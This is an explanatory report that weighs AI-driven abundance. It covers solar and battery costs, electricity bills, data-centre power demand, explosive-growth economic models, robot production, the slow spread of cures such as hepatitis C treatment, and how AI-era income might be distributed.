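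According to the statistics site Our World in Data, solar panels cost $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Installed capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so the price fell by about 24% with each doubling. Under the 20% rule, the 2019 price would have been about $1. By 2025 the price was around 10 cents.

Output has grown just as fast. According to the think tank Ember, solar panels generated 2,131 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, which was 6.9% of the world's electricity and 29% more than in 2023. In the first half of 2025 they generated 31% more than a year earlier. After another decade at that pace, they would generate more than 70% as much electricity as the world uses now. That pace may not last, since the research company BloombergNEF expected slightly fewer new installations in 2026 than in 2025.

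Official forecasters missed this growth for years. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that mark in 2016. Successive editions of the agency's outlook projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept rising. The IEA says that its scenarios show where existing policies lead and are not predictions. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but a weak defence of so many errors in the same direction. So energy forecasts can be too low, even though those for fusion have been too hopeful.

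Almost none of this success came from AI. Panel costs fell 97% between 1980 and 2012, and Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of that decline to government policies that helped markets grow. Germany guaranteed generous payments for solar power, Chinese companies built huge factories, and engineers learned to make more efficient cells with less silicon.

AI could speed up the search for better solar cells and help factories waste less, but panels are now too cheap for this to matter much. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of a large solar plant in 2024 at $691 per kilowatt. Panels cost about 10 cents a watt, or roughly $100 of that. Free panels would cut the plant's cost by only about a seventh, because the rest goes on frames, cables, land, labour, permits and interest. Robots that install panels would reduce the cost of labour,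 which makes Altman's route more promising for solar power than any discovery about the panels themselves.

Batteries have become cheap in the same way. BloombergNEF found that the average battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010, and packs for the grid cost $70.

### Why cheap generation doesn't mean cheap electricity

A household's electricity bill covers both generating power and delivering it. In 2025 an average American home used about 870 kilowatt-hours a month at about 17 cents each, or close to $150. The US Energy Information Administration attributes a little under 60% of the average price to generation and the rest to delivery. Rounding generation's share up to 60% gives the most favorable estimate of the promised gain. The German figures are from the industry association BDEW and are for a household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours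 a year.

| Monthly bill, 2025 | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (in Germany, including the supplier's own costs) | $90 | €47 |
| Wires | $60 | €32 |
| Taxes and levies | Included above | €37 |
| Total | $150 | €116 |
| Total if generation were free | $60 | About €60 |

The last German figure also drops the sales tax on generation. Both households would still pay 40% to 50% of today's bill. Electricity might even be literally too cheap to meter, because a company with no fuel or power stations to pay for could charge a flat monthly fee, as broadband companies do, but that fee would still be around $60.

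Bills can also rise while generation gets cheaper. American households paid about 30% more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2020, even though solar panels had roughly halved in price. Utilities were spending more on wires, and in many places gas plants still set the price of electricity.

Solar electricity also arrives at the wrong time for many uses. Ember estimated in 2025 that storing half of a solar plant's output in batteries until night would raise the cost of each megawatt-hour from $43 to about $76. Storing summer electricity for winter would cost far more. A battery system that costs $125 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 20 years costs $6.25 a year for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, before interest. That comes to under 2 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered if the battery fills and empties every day, but $6.25 if it is used only once a year. Cloudy northern countries will need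 other sources in winter, and a working fusion plant would be worth most there.

New power plants also need permits and a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American projects completed in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier. Long-distance lines can take much longer. Developers proposed SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023, after 17 years of choosing a route, getting permits and fighting lawsuits.

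AI can shorten some of this. Grid operators have to study how each new plant would affect the network, and in 2025 PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states, began working with Google on AI tools to speed up those studies. AI can also get more out of existing wires. Operators usually set a line's limit by assuming hot, still weather, but wind cools the metal and lets it carry more. The IEA estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free up as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines. These gains need no breakthrough and could arrive years before ARC. But AI can't make a county approve new pylons, even if it writes the environmental report overnight.

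### The electricity AI will use

AI companies are also among the biggest new customers for power. *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a live Conversations with Tyler interview, covers why energy is the binding constraint on making chips. Altman put the average ChatGPT query in 2025 at about 0.34 watt-hours, so the electricity an American home uses in a month would power about 2.5 million queries. AI agents that work for hours use far more, and their number grows every month.

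The IEA estimated that all data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. An increase of about 515 TWh over five years is manageable for the world as a whole, since solar output grew by 474 TWh in 2024 alone.

The strain is local, because data centres cluster in a few places and run day and night. They used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The IEA says that delays in grid connections are holding back growth, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support. PJM, a US grid operator, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available at times of high demand. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the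 year after. PJM's independent monitor attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction, which households and other customers pay through their bills.

Bob Mumgaard, the head of CFS, told Axios that AI can help with the supply of energy as well as the demand. It can, but the demand is already here, while the first commercial fusion plants are due in the 2030s.

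### How much energy could people use?

Physics limits energy use, and explosive growth would reach that limit soon. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would rise a thousandfold in about 26 years (ln 1,000 / ln 1.3).

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. A thousand times as much would be 20,000 terawatts, about 16% of the 122,000 terawatts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That is about 39 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, which scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C. Waste heat would also reach 4 watts per square metre once energy use had grown a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year.

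This limit applies to fusion, fission and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but the available land limits how much they can produce. If panels turned 20% of the sunlight into electricity, covering all the land on Earth would yield about 5,000 terawatts.

Ordinary abundance needs much less than this. If everyone in the world used as much energy as an average American, they would use about 75 terawatts in total, nearly four times today's level. The waste heat would be about 0.15 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Solar panels covering less than 2% of the world's land could supply all of this energy, not counting the gaps between panels. If world energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach 75 terawatts in about five years. At the 2024 growth rate of 2.2%, it would take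 about 60 years.

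## Would cheap intelligence make most goods cheap?

Cheap intelligence would make software, advice, design and other intellectual work cheap. A house, a meal or a night in hospital also needs physical work, materials and land, so its price would fall only as far as machines could take over the rest of the work. Standard economic models predict faster growth than any in history if machines can do every job, including building more machines, but the same models can predict much smaller gains if some essential work stays slow or still needs people.

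### Inputs that make more of themselves

An economy makes goods from labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology. It can use its output to build more machines and pay for more research, but it can't manufacture more workers. Each extra machine therefore adds less than the last, until the workers have all the machines they can run.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argued that AI could remove this limit. Later work on explosive growth builds on the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For most of history, he argued, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when richer families began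 to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because an economy could turn extra output directly into more of them.

The ancient growth figures are rough guesses, so the argument depends more on the mechanism than on the trend. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain" and thought stagnation plausible too.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments and put numbers on the loop:

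Y = A · K^β

Here Y is output, A is technology, and K is everything an economy can build, including AI workers. If β is 1, doubling K with A fixed doubles output, just as a second identical factory with identical staff would. Doubling K also funds twice as much research. Because new ideas get harder to find, estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about 25%. Doubling K therefore eventually multiplies output by about 2 × 1.25, or 2.5, so growth speeds up with each round of reinvestment.

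Scarce land or minerals would lower β, because nobody can build more of them. Growth accelerates as long as β is above about 0.68. At that value, doubling K multiplies output by 1.6 directly and by 1.25 through technology, so output also doubles and growth stays steady.

Erdil and Besiroglu also modeled growth without new technology. From estimates of the human brain's computing power, they calculated that an AI as productive as an average American worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output, as many Western countries have done, would grow more than 30% a year.

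That price covers chips and electricity but not a robot body. An industrial robot costs about $100,000, and adding one for each AI worker would raise the required investment from 20% of output to about 83%, although robots should get cheaper. In the formula, workers can also replace equipment very easily. The mix of workers and equipment that gives the fastest growth has only about $6,400 of machines and buildings per AI worker, compared with about $424,000 per American worker on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. The calculation is therefore much more convincing for work done almost entirely on a computer than for farming or construction.

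Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, slow automation and physical limits, and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They thought explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work.

### What Epoch AI's model adds

Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, built the loop into a simulation called *GATE* (2025). It calculates how much computing power comes from spending on chips and research, what share of work tasks AI can do with that power, and how much output results. Some of the output then pays for more AI. In the results Epoch AI published at release, simulated growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.

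Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that economic growth could pass 20% once AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% once it could do 50–70%. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies fail to capture all the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Even then, when AI could do 40% of tasks, growth reached 12%, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the 20th century.

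Some of the simulation's results are very strange. It put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the announced budget of the Stargate data-centre project. It also gave 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and it assumes that AI without a body can replace people at any task. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. The results support that conclusion, but they are poor evidence about when explosive growth would happen.

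### Weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians, for as many minutes, as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Much else has become relatively more expensive in the same way. Since 2000 the price of televisions in the United States, adjusted for quality, has fallen by more than 95%, while hospital prices have more than tripled. Spending shifts towards goods and services that are hard to automate, and these then have a growing influence on how fast the whole economy grows.

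Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They showed that growth could stay limited even if machines did nearly everything, provided that the remaining tasks were essential. A small example shows why. Suppose output needs two complementary tasks in equal shares, such as designing products and building them, and A and B are the productivity of each:

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

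If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes design ten times more productive, output rises to 1.82. If it makes design a hundred times more productive, output rises to 1.98, and it can never pass 2 while B stays at 1. If robots also make building a hundred times more productive, output rises a hundredfold. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law for research projects.

In the formula, half the workers stay on each task, but designers whose work AI has taken over could help with building. That would double B, so output could reach 4 instead of 2.

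The limit also depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0 the two tasks are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, and the higher σ is, the more easily one makes up for a shortage of the other. The example has a σ of 0.5. For other values the formula becomes:

Y = (0.5 · A^ρ + 0.5 · B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

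| σ | Where the value comes from | Limit on output if workers stay put | Limit if they all move to the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | The example above | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | *GATE*'s standard setting | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.7 | Erdil and Besiroglu, for consumers' tastes | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Tasks that replace each other easily | None | None |

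Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the lowest of these values. They calculate that unlimited free software would make the United States at most about 2% richer at a σ of 0.5, because software is about 2% of the economy. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive, roughly all the work that people do at computers, would make the country 18% richer at a σ of 0.3. Those figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If the displaced office workers doubled the workforce in the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already doing them, the 18% gain would be closer to 50%.

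Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines are infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people must do the rest, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. At a σ of 0.3, output would rise only about 3.6-fold if workers stayed in their current tasks. If everyone moved to the remaining 5%, those tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and output could rise about 72-fold. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at those tasks. Weak links therefore limit how long rapid growth can last, but people could still become far richer.

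In their simulations, if AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical evidence behind these simulations is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a measurement they call "heroic". From these estimates, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

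Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's approach but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because AI will automate tasks sooner than Jones expects. The two disagree mostly about timing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which "delays the large gains". Erdil and Besiroglu also expect slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end, since automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Even a very capable AI might therefore raise growth only a little for years, and growth in those years would be a poor guide to what happens once robots can do the remaining work.

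### Could robots remove the second limit?

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that cheap intelligence could make most goods cheap, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Such an AI could plausibly control robots, but somebody still has to build the factories that make them in large numbers.

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast that could happen. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. An economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in a decade. In the third, machines build things atom by atom. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill,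 discusses the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose. Bacteria and duckweed double in hours or days, so fast copying is physically possible, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials at any speed.

Robot production is currently much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output doubles about every three years, on average across all kinds of robots. Production can't rise much above the current trend until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears also limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times what companies make now. At that rate, building one for each of the roughly 165 million American workers would take 330 years. Epoch AI expects manufacturers to raise this limit, and they will have good reason to if a robot's work is worth a worker's wage. But the first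 doublings, which matter most for forecasts about the 2030s, would depend on human builders, existing suppliers and planning permission.

### What economists expect

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. The result was a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

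Acemoglu's method is sound for a tool that does a known list of tasks slightly more cheaply. His list came from studies of what AI could do around 2023, so it leaves out most of what newer systems can do and nearly all physical work. It also misses changes already happening at work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor.

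In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect slow change. They argue that new methods spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, which takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. The argument is strong for hospitals, courts and old companies but weaker for new companies that organise themselves around AI from the start. An AI that could plan the reorganisation might also shorten it.

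Newer forecasts fall between these estimates and the explosive models. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), a collection of published estimates, includes one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in which AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and then adds a percentage point to yearly growth. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares autonomous AI agents with AI that remains a tool. The agents add a mean of 3.8 points a year and a median of 2.6, because a minority of very fast simulations raise the mean.

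For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI beats people at many cognitive and physical tasks and robots can do everything in an autonomous factory. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, while AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the economists' figure would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than under their main forecast.

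These answers are hard to reconcile with the models, because robots that could do all factory work would remove much of the second limit. The economists may expect slow adoption, or strong weak links in care, construction and government. They may also have relied on the past 150 years, when income per person in the leading economies grew about 2% a year as electricity, cars and computers spread. That history deserves weight, but none of those inventions could replace workers in general.

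Some economists also take a much larger change seriously. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman were among more than 200 people who asked governments, in an open letter in July, to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

Investors seem to expect more growth than most economists do. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter calculated that output in 2030 would have to be 5 to 58 percentage points higher to justify current spending on data centres, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. That range is very wide, and the method assumes that investors are right, which they often aren't during a boom.

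### Growth in late 2026

The available figures show a strong economy but not explosive growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November, helped by consumer spending and business investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That rate of productivity growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

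Building a data centre adds to growth during construction, whether or not AI later makes other businesses more productive. The productivity figure is therefore a better test of Acemoglu's view, though it isn't yet conclusive. Epoch AI estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Even with that correction, growth is far below 30%.

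### The economics of "AI 2040"

The boldest recent numbers come from *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to let robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold each year.

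Even with these limits, American output in the plan grows by just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. At today's energy use per dollar, that much output would run into the waste-heat limit. In 2032 the government also pays each citizen a $45,000 dividend, which would cost about $15 trillion for all Americans, roughly half of current annual US output. The reviewer broadly supports the plan but expects growth of 30% to 60%.

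| Source | Assumption | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | Median forecast in every group | 2.5% |
| Morningstar, economists' median | Rapid AI progress | 3.5% by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines everywhere improve like computers | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Potlogea and Ho | AI can do 40% of tasks, all three brakes on | 12% |
| Bayesian Investor | Faster automation than Jones allows | At least 30% by 2040 |
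| *Plan A by AI 2040* | The scenario's own figure, with limits on robots | Just over 80%, 2033–2039 |

Pethokoukis, the pro-growth newsletter writer, wrote in *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) that the economic argument "isn't great" even for a reader who accepts the technological one. He proposed that people can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd, a rule he modelled on the legal idea that a jury may disregard a witness who lies once.

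Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy uses about $2.50 of capital for each dollar it produces in a year. At that ratio, growing 80% a year would mean investing twice the country's entire output. If Americans invested half their output, each dollar of capital would have to produce four times as much as it does now. A factory could do that by running all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, but many factories already run several shifts, and longer hours aren't an option for houses and roads. Growth of 80% a year might be possible for a robot industry, but it is hard to believe for a whole economy within seven years.

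Pethokoukis's rule goes too far, though. Doubts about the growth rate do count against the $45,000 dividend, which depends on extraordinary growth. But the proposal to slow down AI rests on the danger of losing control of it, and that danger could be just as great in an economy growing 5% a year.

### What would stay scarce

Some things would remain scarce even if robots could make any object for almost nothing. Original works by a particular artist are one example, because even an exact copy would not be the artist's own work. In 2005 a damaged painting of Christ sold in New Orleans for just over $1,000 as a copy of a lost work. Experts later attributed it to Leonardo da Vinci, and in 2017 it sold for $450 million.

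Status stays scarce however rich people become, because it depends on rank. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them, such as a place at the most admired university. If everyone became ten times richer, families would bid ten times as much for the same places.

Human attention may also stay expensive. Computers play chess better than any human, yet fans still pay to watch human tournaments. Many patients may likewise want a human nurse, and many parents a human teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Even if the share were 25% and other goods were poor substitutes, their formula gives an eightfold rise in output. Human services would then be expensive compared with everything else, but people would have more free time to provide them.

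Land matters most for ordinary life, because everyone needs somewhere to live. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 and attributed about 80% of the rise since the Second World War to higher land prices. If robots built houses for free, buyers would still have to pay for the land, and richer buyers might push its price up. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land. The shortage is of land near jobs, schools and relatives. Cheap construction could ease it by making tall buildings and fast railways affordable, where local governments allow them.

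## Would the benefits reach everyone?

Cures can take decades to reach most of the people who need them, even after they become cheap. Income may be harder to spread than medicine. If AI and robots did most of the work, poor countries could lose their usual route to growth, and people without savings would depend on governments for a share of the gains.

### Why hepatitis C outlived its cure

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver. In December 2013 American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a tablet that cures 90% to 95% of patients in about 12 weeks when they take it with other antiviral drugs. The World Health Organization estimated in its *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* that 47 million people still had the virus in 2024. About 900,000 caught it that year, only 8% fewer than in 2015, and 240,000 died of it, 12% fewer. Only a fifth of the people eligible for treatment since 2015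 have received it.

Price was the first obstacle, as a course cost $84,000 in the United States. *Egypt's Ambitious Strategy to Eliminate Hepatitis C Virus* (Hassanin, Kamel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Egypt turned down the manufacturer's licence application and then negotiated a price of $900. Egyptian companies later made the drug, and a typical course cost just under $84. At that price, tablets for all 47 million people would cost about $4 billion.

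Finding the patients has proved harder, because most feel well for years. According to *Non-randomised trial of a hepatitis C same-day test and treat model*, health services had diagnosed 36% of cases worldwide by 2022, and only 13% in WHO's African region, where 3% had received treatment. Even in a rich country, a diagnosis often doesn't lead to a cure. In *Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascade*, Wester, Osinubi and colleagues found that only 34% of Americans diagnosed with the virus between 2013 and 2022 had cleared it, against a national goal of at least 80%.

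Hepatitis C also keeps spreading, since a cured person can catch it again. People who inject drugs account for about 44% of new infections, and they each receive an average of 35 clean needles and syringes a year, compared with WHO's target of 300. In *Reimagining Hepatitis C Elimination*, Klein, Kronfli and Young (2026) report that about as many people caught the virus in 2024 as were cured of it, and that 13 countries are on track for WHO's 2030 targets.

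In 2008, a tenth of Egyptians aged 15 to 59 had hepatitis C. The government spent years building treatment centres and a shared patient database, and by September 2018 it had treated 2.4 million people. It then offered free tests to all 62 million adults, at more than 5,000 sites with over 60,000 staff. The budget set aside about as much for screening ($129.6 million) as for treatment ($130.6 million). Better AI might have planned the campaign more cheaply, but the government would still have had to decide to run it.

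### Why smallpox was easier

Smallpox shows how fast a disease can disappear once governments organise against it. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, notes that more than 175 years passed between Edward Jenner's vaccine and eradication. In 1959 governments voted to eradicate the disease but provided no special funds, and little happened. In 1967, 10 to 15 million people were still catching smallpox every year, and WHO began a properly funded programme. The last natural case came less than 11 years later. The Center for Global Development puts the campaign's cost at $23 million a year.

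| | Smallpox | Hepatitis C |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | A distinctive rash | A blood test, often years before symptoms |
| How long people stay infectious | Weeks | Decades, without treatment |
| Immunity after recovery | Usually lifelong | Not reliable |
| Vaccine | Effective, and stable in the heat | None |

WHO's historians warn that these advantages were unique and that the campaign can't serve as a template. Most diseases that Amodei wants to end, such as cancer and Alzheimer's, don't spread from person to person, so health services would have to keep treating or protecting each new generation.

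Amodei also distinguishes curing a disease from eradicating it. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He suggests aiming for the developing world to be substantially healthier by the end of that period than the rich world is today.

Recent drugs have spread slowly. Hepatitis C treatment reached a fifth of patients in about a decade. Effective combination therapy for HIV arrived in 1996, and even with billions of dollars in foreign aid, it took until 2016 for half of the people living with HIV to receive treatment.

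Amodei's best answer is that AI could invent medicines that are easier to deliver, such as malaria vaccines given only once. He also mentions gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through wild mosquitoes and could wipe them out. The history of smallpox supports him, because a freeze-dried vaccine and a simple two-pronged needle cut cases sharply even in countries with poor vaccination programmes. But mosquitoes cross borders, so a gene drive would need the consent of several governments. Amodei also worries that some people will refuse treatments that work.

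### Could poor countries catch up?

Amodei is less confident about income. He describes growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise output per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to China's current level in 5 to 10 years.

China's output was about $13,300 a head in 2024. The table shows how close Africa would come.

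| Growth of the whole economy | Population growth | Output a head after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | None | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year | 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year | 2.5% a year | $2,800 | $4,100 |

Amodei's claim is nearly right after ten years if the population stays the same size, since 20% annual growth would raise GDP per person from $2,000 to about $12,400. But Africa's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, and at that rate the region would need 12 years to reach China's level. Reaching it in five would take growth of nearly 50% a year.

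He adds that if the dream scenario came true, much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American GDP per person of about $75,000. Ten years of 20% annual growth would multiply output by 6.2, so a country would have to start above $12,100 per person to reach that level. China and Mexico would qualify, but India would go from about $2,700 to $16,700.

The best precedent Amodei offers is the growth of roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century. He wants twice that in a region that has recently grown about 4% a year. Equatorial Guinea averaged more than 20% for about a decade after its oil production rose sharply in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor.

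In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel doubt that even the East Asian route to growth would still work. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for underused workers to operate. If machines no longer need workers, cheap labour stops attracting factories, and a country's relative income depends on how much capital it already owns. Natural resources would help only a little, because they earn about 5% of world income.

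Robot factories might still move to poor countries, since they would not need local skilled workers. Foreign owners would then collect much of the income, so a country could match China's output per head while its own people earned far less. Cheap goods would help those people. Mobile phones spread across Africa through ordinary markets, as Amodei points out, but people needed some income to buy them.

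### Who would earn the income?

American workers are already receiving a smaller share of income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned in the country, in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. AI's part in this is uncertain, because the share had already been falling for decades, from about 58% in 1970.

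Trammell and Patel explain why the fall could go much further. Until now, adding machines has soon reduced what each one earned, because there were too few people to run them, while better tools have raised workers' pay. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots could run the machines, extra capital would stay useful however much there was, and its owners' share would rise towards 100%.

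Ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and wealth scores 0.75. Shares in public companies score above 0.9, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income score on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

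Workers could earn more in total even if their share of income fell. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell from 50% to 10%, their total pay would double. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* examines whether demand for goods made by people could keep the share from vanishing, since rich customers may pay extra for them. Without such demand, nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same job, and that cost could fall below what a person needs to live.

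*Dos Capital*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists unstated assumptions behind the forecast of endless inequality, including that governments will respect property claims of any size and that people will still control their investments when AI outthinks them. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the claim that workers' share of income will go to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital can then contain inequality. Someone could accept the first claim and still prefer a different remedy.

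### Basic income and capital accounts

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei warned of an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". His first proposals would slow job losses, for example through wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. If demand for workers fell permanently, he would add long-term support, such as a basic income or universal capital accounts.

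A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, or 13% of current output. In an economy five times as large, it would cost under 3% of output. So a basic income would be easy to afford after explosive growth, but people could lose their jobs well before then, when it would still be expensive.

The usual objection to a basic income is that people would work less. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Working less matters while the economy needs workers, but it would matter much less if machines did the work. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) model an economy in which capital owners receive all the income,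 and they favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy.

A capital account gives people assets instead, so that they own part of what the machines earn. The United States has begun a small version, with a $1,000 deposit for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. Norway's oil fund is a collective version. It holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, and the government's guideline of spending 3% a year amounts to about $9,000 a person. Giving every American a stake that large would take over $100 trillion, more than three times US annual output. Accounts for newborns also do nothing for a 45-year-old who loses a job, and people who sell their assets lose the income from them. Trammell and Patel consider capping how fast people may spend their assets.

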